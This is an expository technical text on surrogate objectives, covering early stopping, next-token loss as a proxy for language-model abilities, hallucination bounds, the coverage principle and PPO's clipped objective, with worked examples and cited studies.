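Engineers sometimes stop training early just to save money, and a run that ends because the budget ran out isn't evidence of their aims. But engineers also complete the full run and then go back to an earlier checkpoint, even though the later network may have a lower training loss. Cost can't explain that choice, because they have already paid for the full run.

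Early stopping can be viewed as fully minimizing a different loss, the original plus a penalty on large weights. For least-squares regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that stopping at time t gives an estimation risk at most 1.69 times that of the penalized solution with penalty strength 1/t. For smooth convex losses, Wu and colleagues show that the two methods give weights pointing within 45 degrees of each other, but that in the worst case the solutions can be infinitely far apart. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) reports that the two methods match exactly only in very particular setups.

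Even where the match is close, the penalized loss is not the one that the code evaluated and differentiated. Its penalty strength depends on when the engineers stopped training, and they chose that moment by looking at held-out performance. So the defender needs some other quantity to explain why the objective was this penalized loss rather than another.

The computed loss produced every change in the parameters, and held-out data was used only to select a point along the training path. That is a reason to call the computed loss the optimizer's objective, but it doesn't show that the people running the optimizer had the same objective.

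An engineer's choice of held-out score is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied the training loss, the score for choosing checkpoints and the final measure of success on 26 tabular and two image datasets. When they chose among all the checkpoints of a complete run, selecting by the final measure often worked as well as or better than selecting by a held-out loss. When the same score also decided when to stop, selecting by the final measure could do worse. One likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps, so it can stay flat long enough to end a run that was still improving. An engineer who wants only accuracy may therefore have good reason to use cross-entropy to decide when to stop.

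Held-out examples usually come from the same population as the training data. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out accuracy is therefore evidence that the engineers cared about R_P rather than R̂, but not that they cared about R_Q. All 50 of D'Amour and colleagues' networks would have scored about equally well on such a test. An eye clinic that tests each candidate network on photographs from its own camera, and rejects those that fail, is choosing by performance on the population it serves.

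## Next-token loss in place of useful language abilities

Developers train language models to predict text but want them to answer questions, write programs and solve math problems. A spam filter, by contrast, does the same job in training as in use, even if the mail changes.

### The probability of a text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. By the chain rule of probability, these predictions multiply to give the probability of a whole text of T tokens:

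Q(x₁, …, x_T) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The next-token loss is the average negative logarithm of the factors:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log Q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The text then has probability 0.01 and a total loss of 4.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The mean loss is 1.54 nats per token. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss, or about 4.6 here.

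Next-token loss is multi-class cross-entropy, with the vocabulary as the classes and the actual next token as the label. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so developers can train on trillions of tokens. They call this stage pretraining because more training usually follows, and they call the resulting model a base model.

As with any cross-entropy, the expected loss is an entropy, here that of the text itself, plus a KL divergence. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. Even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty the word after "My sister's name is". Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so developers can measure only the sum. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating artificial text from sources with known probabilities. They trained models to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the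 next one, but the loss splits in the same way. For one source the entropy was 3.196 nats, so a model with a loss of 3.204 was 0.008 nats above the minimum.

### Why no consistency theorem applies

Bayes consistency relates two losses on the same inputs and labels. For example, the true probability that each message is spam is enough information to minimize the error rate. But you couldn't work out which answers are correct or helpful from the true probability of every next token on the web, because those probabilities only describe how often people write things.

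Suppose 30% of the web pages that answer some medical question repeat a myth. A model with the lowest possible loss gives the myth a probability of 0.3, and a chatbot that samples from that model repeats the myth to 30% of the people who ask. A model that never repeated the myth would have a higher loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that base models do reproduce errors from their training text and that later training removes some, such as common misconceptions.

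Developers could choose a formal target, such as accuracy on a particular exam. Next-token loss would then be a surrogate for exam accuracy, and exam accuracy would be a proxy for usefulness. But the exam's questions and answer key come from outside the training text, so minimizing the loss on that text does not guarantee a good score.

### How an average hides abilities

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and that a model lowers its loss on those tokens by 2 nats, enough to raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.74. The mean loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0002 nats. If commas make up 5% of the text, a second model could get the same reduction by lowering its loss on commas by 0.004 nats, without learning any arithmetic.

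Two models can have the same loss and very different abilities, though they may not in practice. If all abilities improve together during training, the average loss will be a good guide to each of them.

### Evidence that loss tracks ability

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They tested checkpoints from all three on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell, with rank correlations between −0.947 and −0.996. On the other four, which consisted of difficult exam questions and math word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Another 28 models,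 trained from scratch on different amounts of text, mostly fell on the same curves.

This result could have been different. A model gives answer y to prompt x with probability e^(−ℓ(y|x)), where ℓ(y|x) is its total loss on that answer. As Du and colleagues point out, the pretraining loss is instead an average over all the tokens in all the documents. They also kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed, which matters a great deal.

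Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, varied how models reached a given loss. Using one collection of text, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They trained some only on fresh text, some on the same text repeatedly, and some also on paraphrases written by another model. When they plotted benchmark results against the loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve, regardless of training strategy or model size.

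Half of that result is weaker than it looks. Models this small get almost no math or programming problems right, so on those benchmarks Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, which shows that one loss predicts another. For the other half, they measured accuracy on five benchmarks, mostly of reading and common sense, and found that next-token loss did predict how often the models were right.

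### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Liu and colleagues looked for models with the same loss but different abilities. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to worsen its performance on other tasks without changing its loss. They also used a lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss. They then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to see whether it could recover the hidden grammatical structure of the sentences.

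| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had the best loss and the worst accuracy. Near the minimum loss, all models make almost the same predictions, but they can compute them in different ways, some of which give a later classifier more useful information. Larger models were also 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss.

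Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The normally trained model was at a flatter minimum than the spoiled one. Liu and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that the noise in small-batch gradient descent moves a model toward flatter minima once it has reached the lowest loss. That would explain why some of their models kept improving on other tasks after the loss had stopped falling.

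Flatness does not seem to be a general explanation. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in written descriptions of molecules, then used them to predict chemical properties. They saved 17 checkpoints of one model over four passes through the data. The pretraining loss fell throughout, but on 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with a lower loss tended to do worse when they trained a linear classifier or regression on the frozen model. Average performance peaked before the end of the first pass. Measures of flatness did not reliably predict performance either. Making the model larger, however, usually improved both the loss and the predictions.

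Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, compared more than 50 ordinary language models released by different organizations and found that models with the same average loss could have quite different scores on general knowledge and reasoning. They then gave each token in a set of 550 examples its own weight, chosen so that the weighted loss would predict benchmark scores. They fitted the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones.

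For MMLU, a broad exam, weighting the tokens reduced the mean squared error of the predicted score from 0.0240 to 0.00145, so the typical error fell from about 15 percentage points to about 4. The weighting also helped on four of the other five benchmarks. The exception was HellaSwag, in which models choose a plausible continuation of a description, perhaps because that task is so close to ordinary text prediction. For a reasoning benchmark, the highest weights went to tokens that a model can only predict by working something out, such as who holds which ball after a series of swaps. The loss therefore contained the relevant information, but the plain average mixed it with a lot of irrelevant information.

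Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, reached a similar conclusion with harder tasks. They ranked 18 models from six families on six benchmarks of advanced math, science and programming. The rank correlation between a model's loss on generic web text and its accuracy was only 0.36. They then had the models read worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded 80 statistics, such as how often the next token of the solution was among a model's top five guesses. A combination of these statistics had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on benchmarks not used to choose the combination. The models also differed in their training after pretraining, so pretraining does not entirely explain the weak result for web-text loss.

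### Worse after fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, developers continue training a base model on a smaller set of examples, such as good responses to instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints trained on more text did better on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed about as well as a model trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

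To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. For a model that will change later, longer pretraining therefore improves the starting point but also makes the model more fragile, and eventually the fragility can outweigh the improvement.

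Larger changes to the parameters make that turning point come earlier. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate can delay it, but the model may then learn less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines this connection. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may matter mainly for models pretrained on a great deal of text for their size. Many models fit that description. Springer and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

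### What reconciles these results

The studies differ in which models they compare and in how they test them:

| Study | Differences between the models | Test | Did a lower loss go with better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Size, amount of text | Base model as it is | Yes, below a threshold on hard tasks |
| Qin and colleagues | Size, amount of text, repetition or paraphrase | Base model as it is | Yes |
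| Ge and colleagues | Family, training data, later training | Released model as it is | Only loosely |
| Patel and colleagues | Family, training data, later training | Released model as it is | Only loosely |
| Liu and colleagues | Training method, size, length of training | After training a classifier on top or fine-tuning | Results differed at equal loss |
| Sagawa and Kojima | Length of training | After training a linear classifier or regression on top | Often the reverse |
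| Springer and colleagues | Length of training | Before and after fine-tuning | Yes before, not always after |

Loss is a good guide to useful abilities when the models share a corpus and a training recipe and researchers test them without further training. Such models probably acquire much the same abilities in much the same order, so their average loss tracks the individual abilities. When the training data differ, one model can have a low loss because it predicts code well, and another because it predicts news articles well. When more training follows, the outcome also depends on a model's internal representations and on how fragile its parameters are, which the loss does not measure. The OLMo-1B checkpoints are the clearest case, because loss was a good guide to their abilities before further training but a poor guide afterward.

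Abilities are hard to forecast from loss, even within a single run. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a run and used them to predict accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The curves based on loss had an average error of 0.059, compared with 0.024 for those based on worked solutions. On one set of science questions, however, the loss-based curves were far more accurate. A curve that fits early checkpoints well can still mispredict later ones, and early checkpoints contain no information about an ability that appears only below some threshold of loss.

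### Why good predictors make things up

Language models often state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. The medical myth was an error in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Test it on an equal mixture of valid text and randomly chosen errors, and write err_iiv for its error rate, where "iiv" stands for "Is it valid?" If err is the probability that the model itself generates an error, then

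err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often real text scores above the threshold and how often the model's output does.

Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors that score above the threshold plus the share of valid text that scores below it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it generates these errors with a total probability at least equal to their share of E. The share of valid text below the threshold is within δ of the share of the model's own output below it. That output consists of the remaining errors and the valid texts below the threshold, which have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. Twice the classifier's error rate is therefore at most the rate at which the model generates errors, plus |V|/|E|, plus δ.

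Cross-entropy training tends to make δ small. Suppose developers multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so they still sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ, so unless δ is zero, a small change in s would lower the loss. As Błasiok and colleagues argued for classifiers, thorough training should leave few simple adjustments like this that would lower the loss.

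Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They rely on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next observation will be new is about equal to the share of observations that have appeared only once. In this example, about 20% of future questions would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

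A model can reach the lowest possible loss without hallucinating. If the training text contains no errors, a model that matches its distribution perfectly makes none either. A model that always answers "I don't know" also makes no errors, but it predicts text very badly. Hallucination arises because developers have a limited sample and want a model that predicts new text well.

Next-token loss can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose that when people write about an obscure person's birthday, they give a date 95% of the time and say they don't know it the other 5%. A model that has never seen the date lowers its expected loss by spreading a probability of 0.95 over the 365 dates. Those probabilities are an excellent prediction of what somebody would write, but a chatbot that samples from them states a wrong date almost 95% of the time, when its users would rather hear that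 it doesn't know.

Later training could correct this, but popular benchmarks discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is nine points, the same arithmetic as for a spam filter when a lost message counts as nine errors.

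### Predicting every step except the first

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, identified a different problem, which can occur even when the best predictor would do exactly what developers want. They gave models a map of several separate paths leading from a central point, with the connections listed in random order. The models had to write out the path from the center to a given goal.

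During training, the model always sees the correct tokens so far, a method known as teacher forcing. Once it has seen the first step of the correct path, it can find every later step by looking up the one connection that continues from there. Only the first step requires working out which path leads to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Because the model can predict all the later tokens this way, it gets too little signal to learn the first one. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that the model then gets the first step wrong when it is used, and further errors can follow.

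*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that three different models did no better than chance, even with two short paths. This failure barely raises the mean loss. With two paths of 100 steps each, a model that has learned only the shortcut has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the first step and almost zero on the rest. Its mean loss is about 0.007, even though it picks the wrong path half the time.

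When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier steps during training, which makes the shortcut impossible, some models learned the task. That supports their explanation, although the remedy did not work consistently. A model that first traced the path backward from the goal would face only easy steps, because each point on a path has just one predecessor, so the result does not establish a limit on language models in general. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example in which one model miscounted the letters in a word, while a related model that spelled the word out first counted them reliably.

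### The coverage principle

Developers may not need a base model's first answer to be right, because they can draw many answers and keep a good one. In Best-of-N sampling, a model generates N responses and a checker picks the best, for example by running a program against tests. Reinforcement learning also relies on the model producing good responses some of the time. Developers using either method therefore need to know how often good responses are too rare to appear among the samples.

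Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of this. If P(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x in the data and Q(y | x) is the model's probability, then

Cov_N = Pr[ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N ]

where the prompt and response come from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide what happens in the worst cases.

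Suppose every prompt has exactly one good response, and the data always contain it. Model A gives the good response a probability of 0.37 on every prompt. Model B gives it a probability of almost 1 on 90% of prompts and 0.000045 on the other 10%. Both models have a loss of about 1 nat per response.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per response | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Correct with one sample | 37% | 90% |
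| Correct with the best of 100 | Almost 100% | Just over 90% |

Next-token loss does not distinguish between A and B, but a developer who planned to release the model immediately would prefer B, and one who could draw 100 samples and had a reliable checker would prefer A.

Chen and colleagues prove that low coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. A low KL divergence also guarantees it, since

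Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

but the KL divergence here is the total over the whole response. If a model is off by a modest 0.1 nats per token, the total for a 500-token response is 50 nats. With N = 1,000 the bound is then about 8.5, which is useless for a probability.

The main theorem explains why next-token training works better than this bound suggests. A model that fails to cover many responses also gives low probability to many of the training examples, so it can't be the one with the lowest training loss. In one simple family of models, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to the length of the response, but the bound on coverage hardly depends on length. For example, if an answer makes up 0.1% of the data but is missing from the sample, a model may give it a probability of zero. The model's KL divergence is then infinite, even though it leaves only 0.1% of cases uncovered.

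The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data exactly and that training finds the lowest loss on the sample. Ordinary gradient descent can do worse on long responses, and Chen and colleagues prove that rescaling the gradients helps. In their experiments on a graph problem, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did, and a selection method aimed at coverage found better checkpoints than choosing the lowest KL divergence.

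### Pretraining as preparation

Many developers would now say that next-token loss was never meant to produce a useful assistant on its own. Pretraining prepares a model, and later stages teach it which of the things it can write are worth writing. On this view, it hardly matters if a base model repeats a medical myth 30% of the time, as long as the correct answer is also likely enough for later training to favor it. It would be much more serious if the correct answer had a probability of one in a billion.

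This describes current practice better than the idea that next-token loss stands in directly for helpfulness. It explains why developers accept a loss that rewards imitating mistakes, and the coverage theorem gives it some mathematical support. But the theorem requires the training text to contain good responses reasonably often. If only 10% of the responses in the data are correct, Chen and colleagues calculate that the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most ten times the coverage failure, even with ten times as many samples. It gives no guarantee for problems whose good answers are missing from the pretraining text.

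Even on the preparation view, a lower loss is not always better. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which starting from a better next-token predictor did not lead to a stronger final model, and the OLMo-1B results suggest the same. Researchers therefore compare corpora by the performance of the models trained on them. Patel and colleagues, for example, judged the best of 25 corpora to be the one whose billion-parameter model had the highest benchmark accuracy. Loss on each corpus's own text would have been a poor criterion, because repetitive text has low entropy and is easy to predict.

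If the purpose of pretraining is to prepare a model for further training, its target depends on what that training will be. A developer who plans to sample many answers and reinforce the good ones needs a checkpoint with good coverage. One who plans heavy fine-tuning needs a checkpoint whose parameters can change a lot without the model losing what it has learned. These may be different checkpoints from the same run, and neither necessarily has the lowest loss.

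## PPO's clipped objective in place of expected return

In reinforcement learning, engineers often rebuild the surrogate after every batch of data, whereas next-token loss keeps the same formula throughout training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced the best-known example, the clipped objective of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO's formal target is the expected return, the average total reward that a policy collects.

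### The policy gradient and the advantage

Suppose a robot has to get through two doors in a row. At each door it can push or pull, but only pushing works. It gets a reward of 1 if it passes both. If it pushes at the first door with probability p₁ and at the second with probability p₂, its expected return is p₁p₂. A single run either succeeds or fails, but the expected return changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a slope.

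For most tasks nobody can write down such a formula, because nobody knows exactly how the world responds to each action. Engineers can still estimate the gradient by running the policy and averaging over what happens:

∇J(θ) = E_π[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) · A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the policy gradient, where θ stands for the policy's parameters and sₜ and aₜ for the state (the situation) and the action at step t. A_π is the advantage, defined as

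A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

The value V_π(s) is the expected return from state s onward. Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a and then follows its policy. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, the value at the first door is 0.25. Pushing there raises the expected return to 0.5, so pushing has an advantage of 0.25 and pulling has an advantage of −0.25. At the second door, pushing has an advantage of 0.5 and pulling has an advantage of −0.5.

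Following the gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Using raw returns instead of advantages would give the same gradient on average, but with noisier estimates. Engineers don't know the true values, so they train a second network, the value network, to predict them.

The formula is correct only for data from the current policy. After one gradient step the policy has changed, so strictly speaking the engineers should collect new data before taking another. A surrogate lets them take many steps on the same batch.

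### A surrogate that holds near the current policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity that they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002). For any new policy π′,

J(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a)

where ρ_π′(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less if rewards are discounted. An action's advantage is the expected reward plus the expected change in value that follows. Adding these up over a run of the new policy cancels all the intermediate values and leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

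Engineers can't use the identity directly, because ρ_π′ depends on a policy that they haven't run yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues therefore substitute the old policy's visits:

L_π(π′) = J(π) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_π(s, a)

For the two doors this surrogate equals p₁p₂ + (p₁′ − p₁)p₂ + p₁(p₂′ − p₂). The true return is p₁′p₂′, and the difference between them is (p₁′ − p₁)(p₂′ − p₂), which is tiny when both changes are small. Starting from 0.5 at each door:

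| New p₁′ | New p₂′ | Surrogate | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the surrogate rises while the return falls. The robot now always reaches the second door and nearly always fails there, but the surrogate weights those failures as though the robot still reached that door only half the time.

The surrogate and the return have the same value and the same gradient at the current policy. A small change to the policy affects which actions it takes in each state and how often it visits each state. The surrogate leaves out the change in visits, but this doesn't affect the gradient at the current policy, because that change multiplies the average advantage of the policy's own actions in each state, which is zero by definition.

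This doesn't tell engineers how large a step they can take. For that, Schulman, Levine and colleagues prove a lower bound on the return:

J(π′) ≥ L_π(π′) − C · max_s D_KL( π(·|s) ‖ π′(·|s) ), where C = 4A_max γ/(1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage, and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps away count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A new policy that raises the right-hand side above J(π) is certain to improve on π. But with a common discount factor of 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, so the surrogate's gain can outweigh the penalty only if the KL divergence stays below about 0.000013 in every state. PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot had a KL divergence of about 0.02, roughly 1,600 times that limit.

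In "Trust Region Policy Optimization", Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, instead maximizes the surrogate subject to a limit on the average KL divergence. This allows steps of a useful size but gives up the guarantee.

### The clip

TRPO needs expensive calculations to enforce its limit, and PPO replaces them with a change to the surrogate. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, π_θ(a|s)/π_old(a|s). Averaging r·A over the old policy's actions gives the new policy's expected advantage in the same states, by the same reweighting that corrects a sample with too little French mail. For each action in the batch, PPO uses

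min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearer end. With ε = 0.2, a typical setting, there are four cases outside the range:

| Ratio r | Advantage A | r·A | Clipped term | PPO's value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the ratio |
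| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

The gradient vanishes once the ratio has moved more than 20% in the direction the advantage favors. If the ratio has moved in the opposite direction, the gradient remains and pulls it back.

The clipped surrogate is never higher than the unclipped one, but it can still be higher than the return. If the robot's probabilities at the two doors change to 0.6 and 0.4, both surrogates stay at 0.25 while the return falls to 0.24. For the disastrous change in the doors table, however, clipping lowers the surrogate from 0.30 to 0.10.

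In a typical robotics setup, PPO runs the policy for 2,048 steps, estimates the advantages and makes ten passes over the data. It then discards the batch and starts again, using the updated policy as the old policy for the next round. The loss can also include the value network's squared error and a bonus for randomness in the policy.

### Fully maximizing one batch's surrogate

Checking for a shared optimum is the wrong test for PPO, though it made sense for cross-entropy and accuracy, because each PPO surrogate comes from one batch and is reliable only near the policy that produced that batch.

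A bandit is a problem with a single decision, such as choosing between two slot machines. Suppose machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and machine B pays 1 with probability 0.5. The policy plays each machine half the time, for an expected return of 0.55. In a batch of ten plays, five on each machine, A pays twice and B pays three times. B pays more often than A in about 26% of such batches. The batch's average payout is 0.5, so the estimated advantage is 0.5 for each win and −0.5 for each loss.

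| What the engineers maximize | Where the maximum lies | Expected return there |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped surrogate, true advantages | Always A | 0.60 |
| Clipped surrogate, true advantages | A at least 60% of the time | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| Unclipped surrogate, this batch | Always B | 0.50 |
| Clipped surrogate, this batch | A 40% of the time | 0.54 |

With true advantages, maximizing the unclipped surrogate gives the best policy, because a bandit has no later states to account for. The clipped surrogate is flat once the probability of A exceeds 60%, so it scores a mediocre policy and the best policy the same. But the unclipped surrogate is more dangerous to maximize, because on the unlucky batch it makes the policy give up A forever, and the policy then never collects the evidence that A is better. Maximizing the clipped surrogate on that batch loses only 0.01, and later batches can correct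 the mistake.

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues warn that maximizing the unclipped surrogate without a constraint would lead to "an excessively large policy update". They compared the clipped and unclipped versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The surrogate clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the unclipped one averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than random on one task.

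Clipped PPO can settle on a suboptimal policy even when its updates are small. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built a bandit with 100 actions, in which half gave no reward, one gave an average reward of 1 and the rest gave about 0.5. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. If a batch misses the best action, the update makes the mediocre ones more likely, so the next batch is even more likely to miss it. With a learning rate 100 times lower, PPO still failed in 15% of runs, whereas a version with a KL penalty succeeded in all 20.

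### Does a higher surrogate mean a higher return?

A better test of a PPO surrogate is whether the updates that raise it also raise the return. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues ran this test on simulated walking and hopping robots, with the small networks standard at the time.

"A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients" first examines the gradient, which standard code estimated from about 2,000 state-action pairs. For a simulated humanoid, the paper compares such estimates with a nearly exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. The estimates were poor, and some were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with it. They got worse as training went on, although the agents kept improving.

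The value network had a similar problem. It fitted its training targets well, even on new data, but the code built those targets partly from the network's own earlier predictions. Its predictions differed from the robots' actual returns by about 50%. They were still useful, since robots trained without such a baseline earned almost ten times less.

Ilyas and colleagues then measured the surrogate and the true reward at points along the direction of each update. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate followed the true reward much more closely, but PPO's steps still consistently lowered the true reward.

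The surrogate matches expected return only to first order around the old policy, which may explain why more data did not fix PPO's problem. A larger batch makes the surrogate more exact but does not extend the region where it is valid, and PPO takes many steps on each batch without a firm limit on how far the policy moves. The experiment did not isolate this cause, and it does not explain why robots trained with PPO learned at all. The results come from 2018 software and tasks, so they are weak evidence about today's language models.

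Maximizing the measured return directly would not have been easy. Ilyas and colleagues found that, with the usual amount of data, the estimated reward was too jagged to distinguish good parameters from bad ones with it, even though the true reward was fairly smooth.

### How much the clip contributes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine details in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. They include gradually lowering the learning rate, dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread and cutting off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10. They compared the average rewards with and without these details:

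| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with tuned details but no clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The implementation details made more difference than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Some of them also change what the algorithm optimizes. For example, if the code treats a reward of 50 as 10, it estimates a different return from the one the engineers report.

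PPO without the clip did reasonably well here, which seems to contradict its score of −0.39 in the original paper. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues used the same rate for every version, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned it for each one and chose rates about five to eight times lower for PPO without the clip. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) confirm that unclipped PPO stays about as close to the old policy as the clipped version does if the learning rate is small enough.

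Clipping also often fails to keep ratios within its limit. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, and a large step can move a ratio well past 1.2 before the gradient vanishes. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. Garg and colleagues argue that clipping helps mainly by reducing the effect of extreme gradients. When they replaced three of PPO's clipping tricks with an averaging method that resists outliers, the algorithm performed nearly as well as the original.

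### The missing discount

When rewards are discounted, the correct policy gradient multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined eight popular algorithms, including PPO and TRPO. All eight discounted future rewards when estimating advantages but left out the γᵗ factor, and only one of the eight papers mentioned the omission.

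Leaving it out may sound like a harmless simplification, but the resulting update need not be the gradient of anything. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that set the robot's chances of pushing at the two doors, and write p₁° and p₂° for the slopes of p₁ and p₂ with respect to them. Without the outer factor, the average update is

for θ₁: γ p₁° p₂

for θ₂: p₁ p₂°

Differentiating the first component of the update with respect to θ₂ gives γp₁°p₂°, and differentiating the second with respect to θ₁ gives p₁°p₂°. These would be equal if the update were the gradient of a function, but they differ whenever γ is below 1, so the algorithm is not performing gradient ascent on any function.

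Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which exact updates of this kind lead toward the worst possible policy, whether or not one discounts the rewards. Their example gives no weight to future rewards, but they say similar examples exist for long tasks with a discount factor of 0.99 or higher.

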